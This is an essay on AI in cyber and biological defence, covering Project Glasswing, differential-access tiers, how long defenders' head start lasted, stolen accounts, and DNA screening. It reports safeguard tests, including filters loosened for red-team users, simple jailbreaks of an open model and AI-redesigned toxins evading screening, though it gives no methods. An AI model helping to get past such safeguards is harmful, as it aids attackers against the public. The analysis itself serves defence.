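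Most of the funding for Glasswing is for using the model rather than supporting the people who maintain the software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for running the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* says that $2.5 million of the donations went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The split is less lopsided than it looks because credits can also pay for drafting patches, but they don't pay maintainers to review those patches.

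### What public records show

The best independent check came in November from Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 companies and organisations in Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic does not allow to use its models. It uses data from the public system that gives each disclosed flaw its own identifier, and covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on each side of the launch.

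Glasswing members disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws than they would have if their numbers had followed the Chinese firms' trend, or roughly 36 more per member per month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their former level. Disclosed flaws found by the average member's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32. A test using an invented launch date a year earlier showed no effect.

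The size of the increase depends on the comparison. Against 26 large non-Chinese firms, the rise was only about 40 per cent, and that estimate is much less certain. Mosk had to end this comparison in May, because Anthropic then gave about 150 more organisations access, and some of the 26 may have been among them. Disclosures rose most after May, so 40 per cent may well understate the eventual effect, but the Chinese firms are smaller and work under different disclosure rules. It seems safe to conclude that access led companies to find and disclose substantially more flaws, but not that it exactly doubled the number.

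The members were also no slower to repair flaws. Mosk used records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes outside researchers' discoveries to software makers, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Before the launch, though, Glasswing members had resolved only 28 per cent of the initiative's reports within 90 days. Teams that distribute versions of the Linux operating system still passed on fixes in a median of one day.

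These measurements cover only disclosed flaws. An extra 36 a month for each member comes to about 2,800 across the group in six months, while Anthropic's larger group of partners reported over 10,000 serious flaws in one month. The groups and counts are not directly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that many flaws remain unpublished and unrepaired. A company's published repair times can stay steady while its backlog of undisclosed flaws grows.

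Many outside researchers earn their living from bug bounties, the payments that companies make for reports of flaws, and they now had to compete with Mythos Preview in Glasswing members' code. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on such code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there after the launch, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some of the fall may be the continuation of an earlier decline. If the estimate is roughly right, Glasswing also improved software whose makers had no access to the model.

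**Attacks** are the outcome that matters most, but the evidence on them is weaker. The share of members' newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, because members disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. Mosk's data show no change in the number of exploited flaws, but a moderate rise or fall would not have been detectable.

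So there is no sign that the extra disclosures caused more attacks, and no proof that they prevented any. Mosk points out that before Glasswing began, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so any benefit might appear later. Defenders also had Mythos Preview during these months while attackers did not, so we can't infer much from these results about what will happen once attackers have equally good tools.

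### When repair is the limit

A simple model shows why finding more flaws may not help. Let *F* be the number of flaws that defenders find, *R* the number they can repair each week and *H* their head start in weeks, which is the time before attackers have an equally good tool. Then:

*flaws fixed before attackers catch up = the smaller of F and R × H*

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose defenders find 1,000 flaws, can repair 50 a week and have a head start of 12 weeks. They can repair 50 × 12 = 600 flaws in that time, leaving 400. If a better AI model finds 10,000 flaws instead, they still repair only 600, because repair was already the limit.

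Doubling the repair rate to 100 flaws a week lets defenders fix up to 1,200 flaws during a 12-week head start. If they found only 1,000, they can fix them all and would benefit from finding more. If they found 10,000, they can fix 1,200, twice as many as before. Doubling the head start to 24 weeks instead would have the same effect.

The model treats all flaws as equally important. A better search could still help if it found more dangerous flaws and the team fixed those first, but this needs reliable severity ratings. The model also assumes that sorting reports takes no time. If a team has 6,000 hours and each repair takes ten, it can fix 600 flaws. But if the team must also spend half an hour reading each of 10,000 reports, reading takes 5,000 hours and leaves time for only 100 repairs. The extra reports then reduce the number of flaws fixed, which is why a maintainer might sensibly ask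 Anthropic to slow down.

Publishing a patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. If 70 per cent of users install a patch before attackers have an exploit, the other 30 per cent may be in more danger than they were when the flaw was secret. Earlier research that Mosk cites found that disclosures and patches both raise the number of attacks in the short run. A capable model shortens the time an attacker needs to turn a patch into an exploit, which makes slow installation more dangerous.

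"Fixed" in the formula should therefore mean installed, and *R* should be the rate of the slowest of the eight steps. For a large company repairing its own online service, the slowest step may be testing. For an open-source library, the limit may be how much time one volunteer has in the evenings, and for a hospital it is probably installation. AI that drafts patches helps the volunteer if they can trust the drafts, but it does little for the hospital.

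### Will defenders or attackers benefit more?

Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage eventually, because developers will catch flaws before release. This largely removes the slow steps at the end of the eight, since nobody has to disclose the flaw or persuade customers to install a fix. Attackers also have no earlier version to compare with the corrected one. A faulty fix does less harm at this stage because it breaks a test build rather than a system in use, such as a hospital's.

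Defenders could also use formal verification to remove some kinds of flaw for good, but it has been too expensive for most software. Guo and colleagues note that the proofs for seL4, a small and very secure operating-system core, took specialists tens of person-years. If AI does most of that work, many more programs could have such proofs.

This forecast will come true only if developers scan new code at least as fast as they write it. AI also writes insecure code. In tests that Guo and colleagues collected, models from 2023 and 2024 did so between 35 and 47 per cent of the time. Newer models are probably better, but they also write far more of the world's software. Small developers would need to use these scanners too, and they have less money and expertise than Mozilla.

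Guo and colleagues, whose review came largely from the University of California, Berkeley, concluded in 2025 that AI would help attackers more in the short term. They gave several reasons:

- Most defensive tools are dual-use, including those that reproduce flaws.
- Attackers can tolerate unreliable AI, because one success in many attempts may be enough. Defenders can't deploy a patch that works most of the time.
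- Testing and installing patches takes a lot of labour, and some old systems never receive any.
- AI makes more targets worth attacking.

The last reason comes from a small economic model. An attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success, *p*, is greater than its cost, *C*, divided by the value of the target, *V*. If a hypothetical target is worth $20,000 and an attack costs $5,000, the attacker needs a better than 25 per cent chance of success. If AI cuts the cost to $200, the attacker needs only a better than 1 per cent chance. Small organisations that used to be not worth attacking may therefore become targets.

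Guo and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that attackers and defenders may find different flaws in the same program, because a model's output is partly random. This matters more when a program has many flaws. If defenders fix 600 of a program's 6,000 flaws and an attacker then finds one of the original 6,000 at random, there is only a 10 per cent chance that the defenders have already fixed it. If the program had 700 flaws to begin with, the chance would be 86 per cent. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in major software. Mosk's finding that the number of exploited flaws stayed the same is consistent with a large number of remaining flaws, but also with a benefit that has yet to appear.

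Part of the review is now out of date. In one test it reports, GPT-4 judged pairs of program functions, one flawed and one not, and got both right in only 13 per cent of pairs. A year later, Mythos Preview was finding thousands of serious flaws. The review also found that organisations hardly used AI to write patches for real security flaws, but Claude Security's customers now do so routinely. The review's argument about installing patches has held up much better. Mosk could not measure how quickly users install patches, and neither Anthropic nor its partners have published evidence that AI has made installation faster.

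Expert opinion has not changed much either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 national security experts in a project that began in October 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 57 per cent thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term. More than eight in ten said AI would very likely improve every defensive capability they were asked about. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also expects attackers to have the advantage in the near term and sees long-term potential for defence. These are informed opinions, not measurements, and people who work in security may be inclined to expect trouble.

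The two forecasts mostly concern different periods and different software. A browser that updates itself and has a well-funded security team is a good candidate for lasting improvement, and Firefox may already be an example. Software that depends on a volunteer to write the patch and a busy technician to install it will probably become more dangerous before it becomes safer. How long that danger lasts depends more on how quickly people write and install patches than on further improvements in finding flaws.

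### Equipment that nobody can patch

The hardest case is old equipment for which no patch will ever exist. The maker may have gone out of business or stopped supporting the product, or the flaw may be in the hardware itself. In the repair model, *R* is then zero, so no flaws get fixed, no matter how many defenders find or how long a head start they have.

Even when patches exist, some organisations take so long to install them that they stay vulnerable. Song (2025), in *Frontier AI in Cybersecurity*, reports that hospitals take an average of 471 days to deploy fixes. A hospital can't easily switch off a scanner or a patient monitor to test new software, and it may have few staff who know how to do the testing. Ee and Kraprayoon include hospitals, utilities and port authorities among the "trailing-edge organizations", which run important systems but have long spent too little on security.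 Many of these organisations got by because skilled human attackers were scarce and nobody bothered to attack them, but cheap AI attacks remove that protection.

Cheap routers and cameras have a similar problem. Mosk found that most of the exploited flaws in Chinese firms' products were in such devices, which attackers infect in large numbers and use together. The first evidence of exploitation came a median of 175 days after the flaw became public, compared with the same day for Glasswing members' products. Some of that delay reflects slower detection, but attackers evidently still found the devices worth attacking months after the flaws became public.

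Knowing about a flaw can help even when nobody can patch it. The owner can disconnect the device, put it behind another machine that blocks dangerous commands, or prioritize replacing it. Ee and Kraprayoon make this point about hardware, which can stay in service for decades after a flaw is discovered. They cite Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and argue that early warning gives defenders time to devise workarounds before attacks begin.

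Coordinated disclosure doesn't fit these cases well. Its 90-day deadline pressures the maker to produce a patch, but if no patch is possible, publication mainly helps attackers. Permanent secrecy is also a poor answer, because attackers with a comparable model may find the flaw themselves, and owners who don't know about it have no reason to disconnect the device. It would be better to tell owners privately and give them time to isolate or replace the device before publication. This works for equipment in a few hundred power stations whose operators are known, but not for millions of home cameras.

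Better AI could speed up some of this work. ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, is putting more than $40 million into a programme called UPGRADE, which is building tools that automatically find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is making a digital copy of a whole hospital's systems so that engineers can test patches without putting patients at risk. That could reduce the 471 days considerably for equipment that has patches. Hospitals will have to pay to isolate or replace the rest, and can at best use an AI model to decide which machines to deal with first.

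## Giving defenders access before attackers

Under *differential access*, a developer gives vetted defenders a capability earlier, or in a stronger form, than the public. The aim is to give defenders time to fix more flaws before attackers catch up, even if repairs don't get any faster. Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term in a May 2025 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The developer can widen the gap between attackers and defenders (the "differential") by keeping a dangerous capability away from attackers and by helping defenders use it.

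If a developer keeps a model entirely to itself, it withholds the model from attackers but also from anyone who could use it to repair a power company's software. Differential access gives the model to people selected for the defensive work they do, and the public may never get the stronger version. An ordinary staged release also starts with a few users, but they may be whoever is convenient. The developer then deals with any problems and lets in more users until everybody has the same product.

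Export controls are government rules on which countries or foreigners may have a technology. They may exclude a hospital abroad while doing nothing to stop a criminal at home. Developers must also follow them whether or not they agree, as when a US directive suspended all access to two Anthropic models in 2026. Differential access most closely resembles coordinated disclosure, but it gives defenders a head start on finding flaws in general rather than giving a maintainer a head start on one flaw.

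### Three approaches

IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* sets out three approaches, which become stricter as the capability becomes more dangerous:

- **Promote Access** is for lower-risk capabilities. The developer opens them to everyone and actively encourages important defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage Access** is for medium-risk capabilities. The developer controls who gets them, gives some defenders priority and helps those defenders use them.
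- **Deny by Default** is for the highest-risk capabilities, which IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* equates with those of a nation state. Nobody gets access unless the developer selects them, but it must still select some defenders.

To choose between them, the developer first tests what the model can do, including what others could make it do with further training or extra tools. It then sets a goal, such as early access for researchers who look for software flaws, and grades the possible recipients. It chooses an approach and sets up the technical controls only after these steps.

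IAPS grades defenders on how securely they can use the capability and how much society depends on them. These two criteria often conflict. For example, people nearby depend on a regional hospital, but it may be bad at protecting its passwords. Combining both criteria into a single "defender level" hides the most difficult decision, which is whether to give access to important defenders with weak security.

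Project Glasswing began as something close to Deny by Default. Ee and Kraprayoon's 2025 report had proposed "small, trusted coalitions" of developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three became Glasswing partners.

### How defenders get access

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that the company was merging Glasswing with a second scheme, which had given vetted security teams less restricted versions of its weaker models. The combined programme has three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide for applicants, gave these terms in early December:

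| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks and writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised practice attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

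An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a security-testing firm must also provide evidence Anthropic can check independently, such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own testing team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

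Applicants must also protect their own accounts. Red Team Access requires background checks on staff, devices that the organisation controls, and a phishing-resistant login method. Anthropic takes the applicant's word for some requirements and uses software to enforce others, such as the expiry of API keys.

Even for approved users, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and physical damage in every tier. A firm approved to test its own systems needs separate permission to work for clients.

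The company also keeps participants' data to look for misuse, and by default people review the automatic alerts. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) puts the default storage period for Mythos conversations at 30 days. Some customers have an exemption, and the company stores none of their data. An exemption protects a bank's secrets, for example, but also removes the record investigators would want if a bank employee misused the model.

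### One model, two versions

Anthropic sells its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that the underlying model is the same, but Fable has stronger safeguards and any paying customer can use it. Anthropic's system passes Fable requests that touch on sensitive cybersecurity or biology to a weaker Opus model. Approved organisations use Mythos, which lacks some of these restrictions. Both had reached version 5.2 by November 2026.

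Anthropic can therefore train one model and vary the filters around it for each customer. It tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated multi-stage attacks, attempting each five times. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the ordinary filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access settings, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team settings, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

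So the tiers differ sharply in what they allow. The 46 blocks don't show that Defense Access is too strict, because that tier isn't meant for carrying out whole attacks. A better test for defenders would count how often the filters interrupt malware analysis, and Anthropic warns approved users to expect some interruptions.

OpenAI's general-purpose models refuse some requests because of their training, so they still refuse them when an outside filter is switched off. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI measured how often its models responded to requests for advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5 per cent with the filters on and 2 per cent with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI had trained to refuse less and to do some security tasks better, responded to 95 per cent.

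The extra training has drawbacks. OpenAI has to produce and protect a second model, and GPT-5.6-Cyber scored worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, apparently because its reports were sometimes too short. Neither company's method works for an open-weight model, because users can remove such protections.

### Anthropic's closed group and OpenAI's wider programme

Anthropic's Project Glasswing had only about 50 partners in April 2026. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new partners added industries that were mostly missing from the first group, including power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose them for the damage that an attack on their software could do, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. It kept the group small because it didn't have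 safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, and knew of no other developer that did.

OpenAI gave many more defenders access. It vets security users through Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its larger Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *Daybreak securing the world* argued that such defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) said that thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September.

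That figure is ten times Glasswing's membership, but comparing the two is unfair to Anthropic because one organisation may have several workspaces, and many Daybreak members had weaker access than Glasswing's partners. Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, offers general-purpose models with fewer filters. Only Daybreak Red includes the specially trained cyber models. The 2 per cent response rate above came from a model with Blue access.

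The two companies' policies have since moved closer together. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In August it made Mythos 5 available through its Claude Security product (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it opened Mythos 5.1 to all three tiers, including individuals with Defense Access.

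OpenAI restricted access to its strongest model more tightly. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra for security research, to a small number of Daybreak Red customers, and said the rest of that tier would get access over the following weeks. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical", as it had Astra.

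The caution is understandable if OpenAI's results are right. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that the company's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. International Business Times notes that outsiders had verified little of this. Through its Fairwind Program, Google has also begun offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

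### How long the head start lasted

Defenders' head start with Mythos Preview began in early April 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and might release them without safeguards against misuse. The same month, Ee and Kraprayoon estimated that open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier, which would also mean comparable models around December. In July, AISI estimated that two leading Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind, which would mean comparable models between August and November.

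The earliest date was about right for one important skill, turning a known flaw into a complete exploit. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August, and Anthropic tested it on ExploitBench, which measures this skill. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be chance. Anthropic also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with fairly simple techniques. So for this skill, the first Glasswing partners had a head start of four to five months.

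Open models were further behind on complete attacks. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Progress also varied between models. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, then the strongest open-weight model at computer attacks, and found it well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

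Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting a competitor's free model as dangerous. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which doesn't sell AI models, also put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American systems. A defender planning for the next model should probably assume that attackers will be able to write equally good exploits about four months later, and that automating equally good attacks on whole networks will take them somewhat longer.

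Most defenders got less time than that. The roughly 150 partners who joined in June had two or three months before GLM-5.3 came out. A hospital that joined in October had no head start on the exploits that Mythos Preview could write. But it did get Mythos 5.1, a newer model, which gave it a new lead over attackers using GLM-5.3. Defenders can keep this lead as long as the best closed models keep improving, but they have only a few months to fix whatever each new model finds.

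The first partners did not finish their work in the time they had. They and the later members had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by the end of July. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in October, when it launched a new programme for infrastructure and open-source software, that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). Ee and Kraprayoon had warned in June that a head start would be wasted unless somebody also helped defenders use their access to fix flaws.

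### A hospital with no security staff

Regional hospitals qualify for Anthropic's Defense Access, according to *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, NexPanamá's Spanish version of the October announcement. But somebody has to set up the account, meet the login requirements and understand what the model finds. A hospital with no security staff has nobody who can do this, so access alone is of almost no use to it.

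A *managed service* suits such a hospital better. A security firm's employees run the model, check its work and give the hospital the finished result, such as a report or a corrected program, so the hospital never uses the model directly. Anthropic accepts applications from firms that want to offer such a service. OpenAI's partners sell more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models.

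To help pay for defensive work, OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help over six months, giving priority to organisations with little money for security. It is also running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports American public bodies, including public hospitals. The pilot begins with local governments and water systems. OpenAI itself valued the package at $1 billion, and credit for using a model is worth much less to a hospital than money to pay a technician.

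All this supports the objection that differential access favours large firms. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American companies. The best reply is that everyone uses those companies' software, so when Mozilla repairs Firefox, it also protects hospitals outside Glasswing. That is true of widely used software, but such repairs don't fix a hospital's own badly configured network or a scanner whose maker isn't in any of these programmes.

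Small open-source projects are in between, since they have few resources but many users. OpenAI's *Daybreak* describes Patch the Planet, a scheme in which experts check what the models find and test the fixes before a maintainer sees them. The scheme has covered 65 projects, reported 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. Anthropic has set up a $35 million fund for open-source security and offers projects free scans. These efforts answer part of the objection reasonably well, but most came months after the large firms had started.

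### A foreign ally's power grid

A power company in an allied country can apply for Defense Access like anyone else, and Anthropic says this tier suits most operators of critical infrastructure. To run practice attacks on the grid's controls, the company needs Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews each of those applications with the US government. OpenAI planned in September to extend its subsidised programme to partner countries.

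The ally therefore depends on a foreign company's judgement and, for the most sensitive work, on a foreign government's too. Anthropic's reasons for caution are sensible. In October, its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed the risks that somebody might divert the capability to another use and that a government might compel an organisation to hand over its access. But a power company can't do much about the second risk, which depends on its own country's laws.

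Critics say private companies shouldn't decide who is protected, and the two main developers seem to decide differently. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, while OpenAI names defence and law-enforcement organisations among Daybreak's users. A police unit that investigates ransomware, or a firm that works for one, might get different answers from the two companies. An applicant that Anthropic turns down can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

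Somebody has to choose who gets the model, because giving it to everyone would include attackers. The developer can also see how people use its model and cut off their access. Anthropic has published its criteria, and organisations that it rejects can still use its ordinary models to review code and patch known flaws. These are good reasons for developers to run the programmes, but they don't show that developers should have the final say over who gets access.

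Outsiders also find it hard to judge whether the restrictions are justified. TNW's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* observed that the claims about the model all came from Anthropic, with no published independent audit, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Mosk's study has since supplied some independent evidence, but it doesn't settle how dangerous a wider release would have been. An ally that worries a company or government might cut off its access would be wise to keep a good open-weight model on its own computers.

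### An independent researcher

Many useful security researchers work alone, and a filter can't reliably distinguish them from criminals based only on their requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from frontier models. Hugging Face had just encountered the same problem while investigating a real break-in.

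Vetting partly answers this objection, because the developer can consider who is asking as well as what they ask. But it can't establish what someone will do next. A researcher who seems honest and whose identity has been verified may still test a system without its owner's permission. OpenAI says it has added checks on whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches what the user is authorised to do, but such checks depend on accurate information about who owns which system.

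Anthropic offers people who work alone only Defense Access, so they can confirm that a flaw is real but can't use the tier meant for developing exploits. OpenAI said in August that approved individuals could apply for both its tiers. Anthropic has some reason for caution, since a lone researcher has no employer to run background checks or manage their computer. But the restriction also limits how much these researchers can help other companies. Mosk found that outside researchers reported more flaws in other companies' software after Glasswing began, and those companies often lack a frontier model of their own. A cautious developer could accept a public record of responsibly reported flaws in place of an employer, since it is good evidence that a person can be trusted.

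### A stolen account

A thief who takes over an approved account gets all the access its real user was vetted for. The developer's identity checks can't prevent this, because they were done before the theft. The remaining defences are to make accounts harder to steal, limit how long a stolen one works, and detect changes in how an account is used.

Since September, OpenAI has required people with individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, small devices that confirm a login. By default, programs that use GPT-6 Cyber must also connect from an approved network, so a thief needs more than a copied password. Anthropic let Defense Access users keep secret keys for up to seven days but planned to stop accepting such keys on 15 December. Seven days is a long time for a thief to have a capable model, since GPT-6.2 Astra usually broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in less than a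 day.

The risk grows with the number of members. Suppose each organisation has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of an account in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one organisation loses control of an account is about 40 per cent with 50 members, 87 per cent with 200, and close to certain with 2,000. A developer that wants to reach hundreds of thousands of defenders has to assume that some unauthorised people will get in.

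This is the strongest argument for a small group, but a stolen login does less lasting harm than stolen weights because the developer can close the account as soon as it notices the theft. Before then, the thief might collect many of the model's answers and train another model on them, a technique called *distillation*, which Ee and Kraprayoon describe as very hard to stop. Closing the account doesn't undo that or recover any exploits the thief has already copied.

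Giving most members only the access they need limits the damage from a stolen account. If someone steals a hospital's Defense Access account, the filters will still block most attempts at a complete attack, as they did in 46 of Anthropic's 50 trials. A stolen Red Team account is much more dangerous, which is a good reason to cap the number of Red Team users and check them more thoroughly. Developers can reasonably admit many more defenders to the lower tier than to the higher one, provided they monitor both and keep enough records to investigate problems.

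## Defending against AI-assisted biological attacks

Mozilla can send a fix for a flaw in Firefox to its users' computers within days, but protecting people from an engineered virus can take much longer. Defenders have to make a vaccine or a drug, test it, distribute it and persuade people to accept it, and each step can take months. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because doctors can't take back an injection the way a company can withdraw a faulty update.

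Attackers also face physical obstacles. Producing a pathogen takes a laboratory, materials, equipment and practical skill, whereas anyone can copy a software exploit. Defenders can therefore intervene at points that have no equivalent in software, such as the companies that make DNA to order. The value of these interventions depends on how much AI helps attackers overcome the physical obstacles.

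### How much AI helps an attacker

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), which tested 153 novices on practical laboratory work. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Both groups started with little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent succeeded, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

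These percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that people with language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at an individual task as those without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

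Novices gain much more from AI when the work is entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The one exception was a set of long written answers about virology, where novices did about equally well with and without the models. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a model can explain a procedure much more easily than it can teach someone to carry it out.

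Developers' reports on newer models are more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

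The trial by Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved in a laboratory with models from 2025, while Anthropic's system card assessment concerned how much a 2026 model could help attackers who already have money and expertise. A model could be very useful to a trained virologist and still leave a beginner unable to keep cells alive. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the effect of the newest models on beginners is unknown.

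AI is also getting better at designing biological material. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect pathogens made with AI, notes that in April 2025 the US National Academies judged AI tools unable to design a virus from scratch. Five months later, researchers published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. The genomes closely resembled natural ones, so existing screening could still detect them, and they arguably weren't designed from scratch in the sense the Academies meant.

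Attempts to produce malicious proteins seem to be very rare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, told reporters that the number of people who had tried was "close to zero", according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. A company can't count the orders its screening missed, but if attempts were common, other evidence of them would probably have emerged.

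### Screening DNA orders

A researcher who designs a protein on a computer needs DNA that encodes it, and many laboratories buy that DNA from specialist companies. These companies use software to compare each order with sequences known to be dangerous. If the software flags an order, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for wanting the DNA, such as vaccine research, before deciding whether to fill the order.

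Screening software does well on ordinary sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sent test sequences to the developers of several tools without revealing which sequences were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and correctly classified more than 97 per cent of the full set.

In late 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft began to investigate whether screening software would recognise proteins that AI had redesigned. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) describes the method. The team used three open-source AI models to generate sequences for 76,080 variants of 72 proteins of concern, mostly toxins. Another AI tool predicted the shape of each variant, which gave the team a rough idea of whether it would work. Four developers of screening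 software then tested their products on the sequences. Nobody made any of the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been harmful.

The tools could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences, as Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in the journal *Science*. The developers then improved their software. These are the main detection rates:

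| Stage | Variants counted | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair, one tool | All | About 23 per cent |
| After the repair, average | All | 72 per cent |
| After the repair, average | Those most likely to work | 97 per cent |

The first two figures come from Ticong (2025), *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and the third from a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 23 and 97 per cent detection rates don't make a valid before-and-after comparison, because the 97 per cent leaves out variants that probably wouldn't work and the 23 per cent describes only one tool. The preprint implies that at least one of the other tools was already reliable.

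In July 2026, the same team published a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues). Two of the four repaired screening tools held up without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. The team also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins which suggests that current design tools may not be good enough to defeat the repaired software. They expect design tools to improve, though, and no software that screens orders by predicting what a sequence does is ready for use.

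Some of the paper's co-authors worked for DNA makers and screening companies, and had a commercial interest in showing that the repairs worked. But the project depended on their cooperation, and they did publish their products' failures. The project is still a good example of defenders using AI to find a weakness and repair it before anyone is known to have exploited it.

### Who may see the study's data

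The team borrowed its approach from coordinated disclosure in software. It worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months on the tests and repairs, and published only after companies had widely adopted the patches. It still withheld some of its data and methods because an attacker could have used them.

Under the arrangement described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the restricted material and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS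 an endowment to fund this work permanently.

*Science* accepted these terms, and Microsoft believes it was the first leading journal to formally endorse this kind of tiered access. Tiered access makes the results harder to check because sceptical scientists need permission to see the evidence. AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, but Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the study, works there. It would be better if people with no connection to the study decided on requests from its critics. Still, unlike complete secrecy, tiered access lets qualified outsiders repeat the work.

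### What better screening software can't fix

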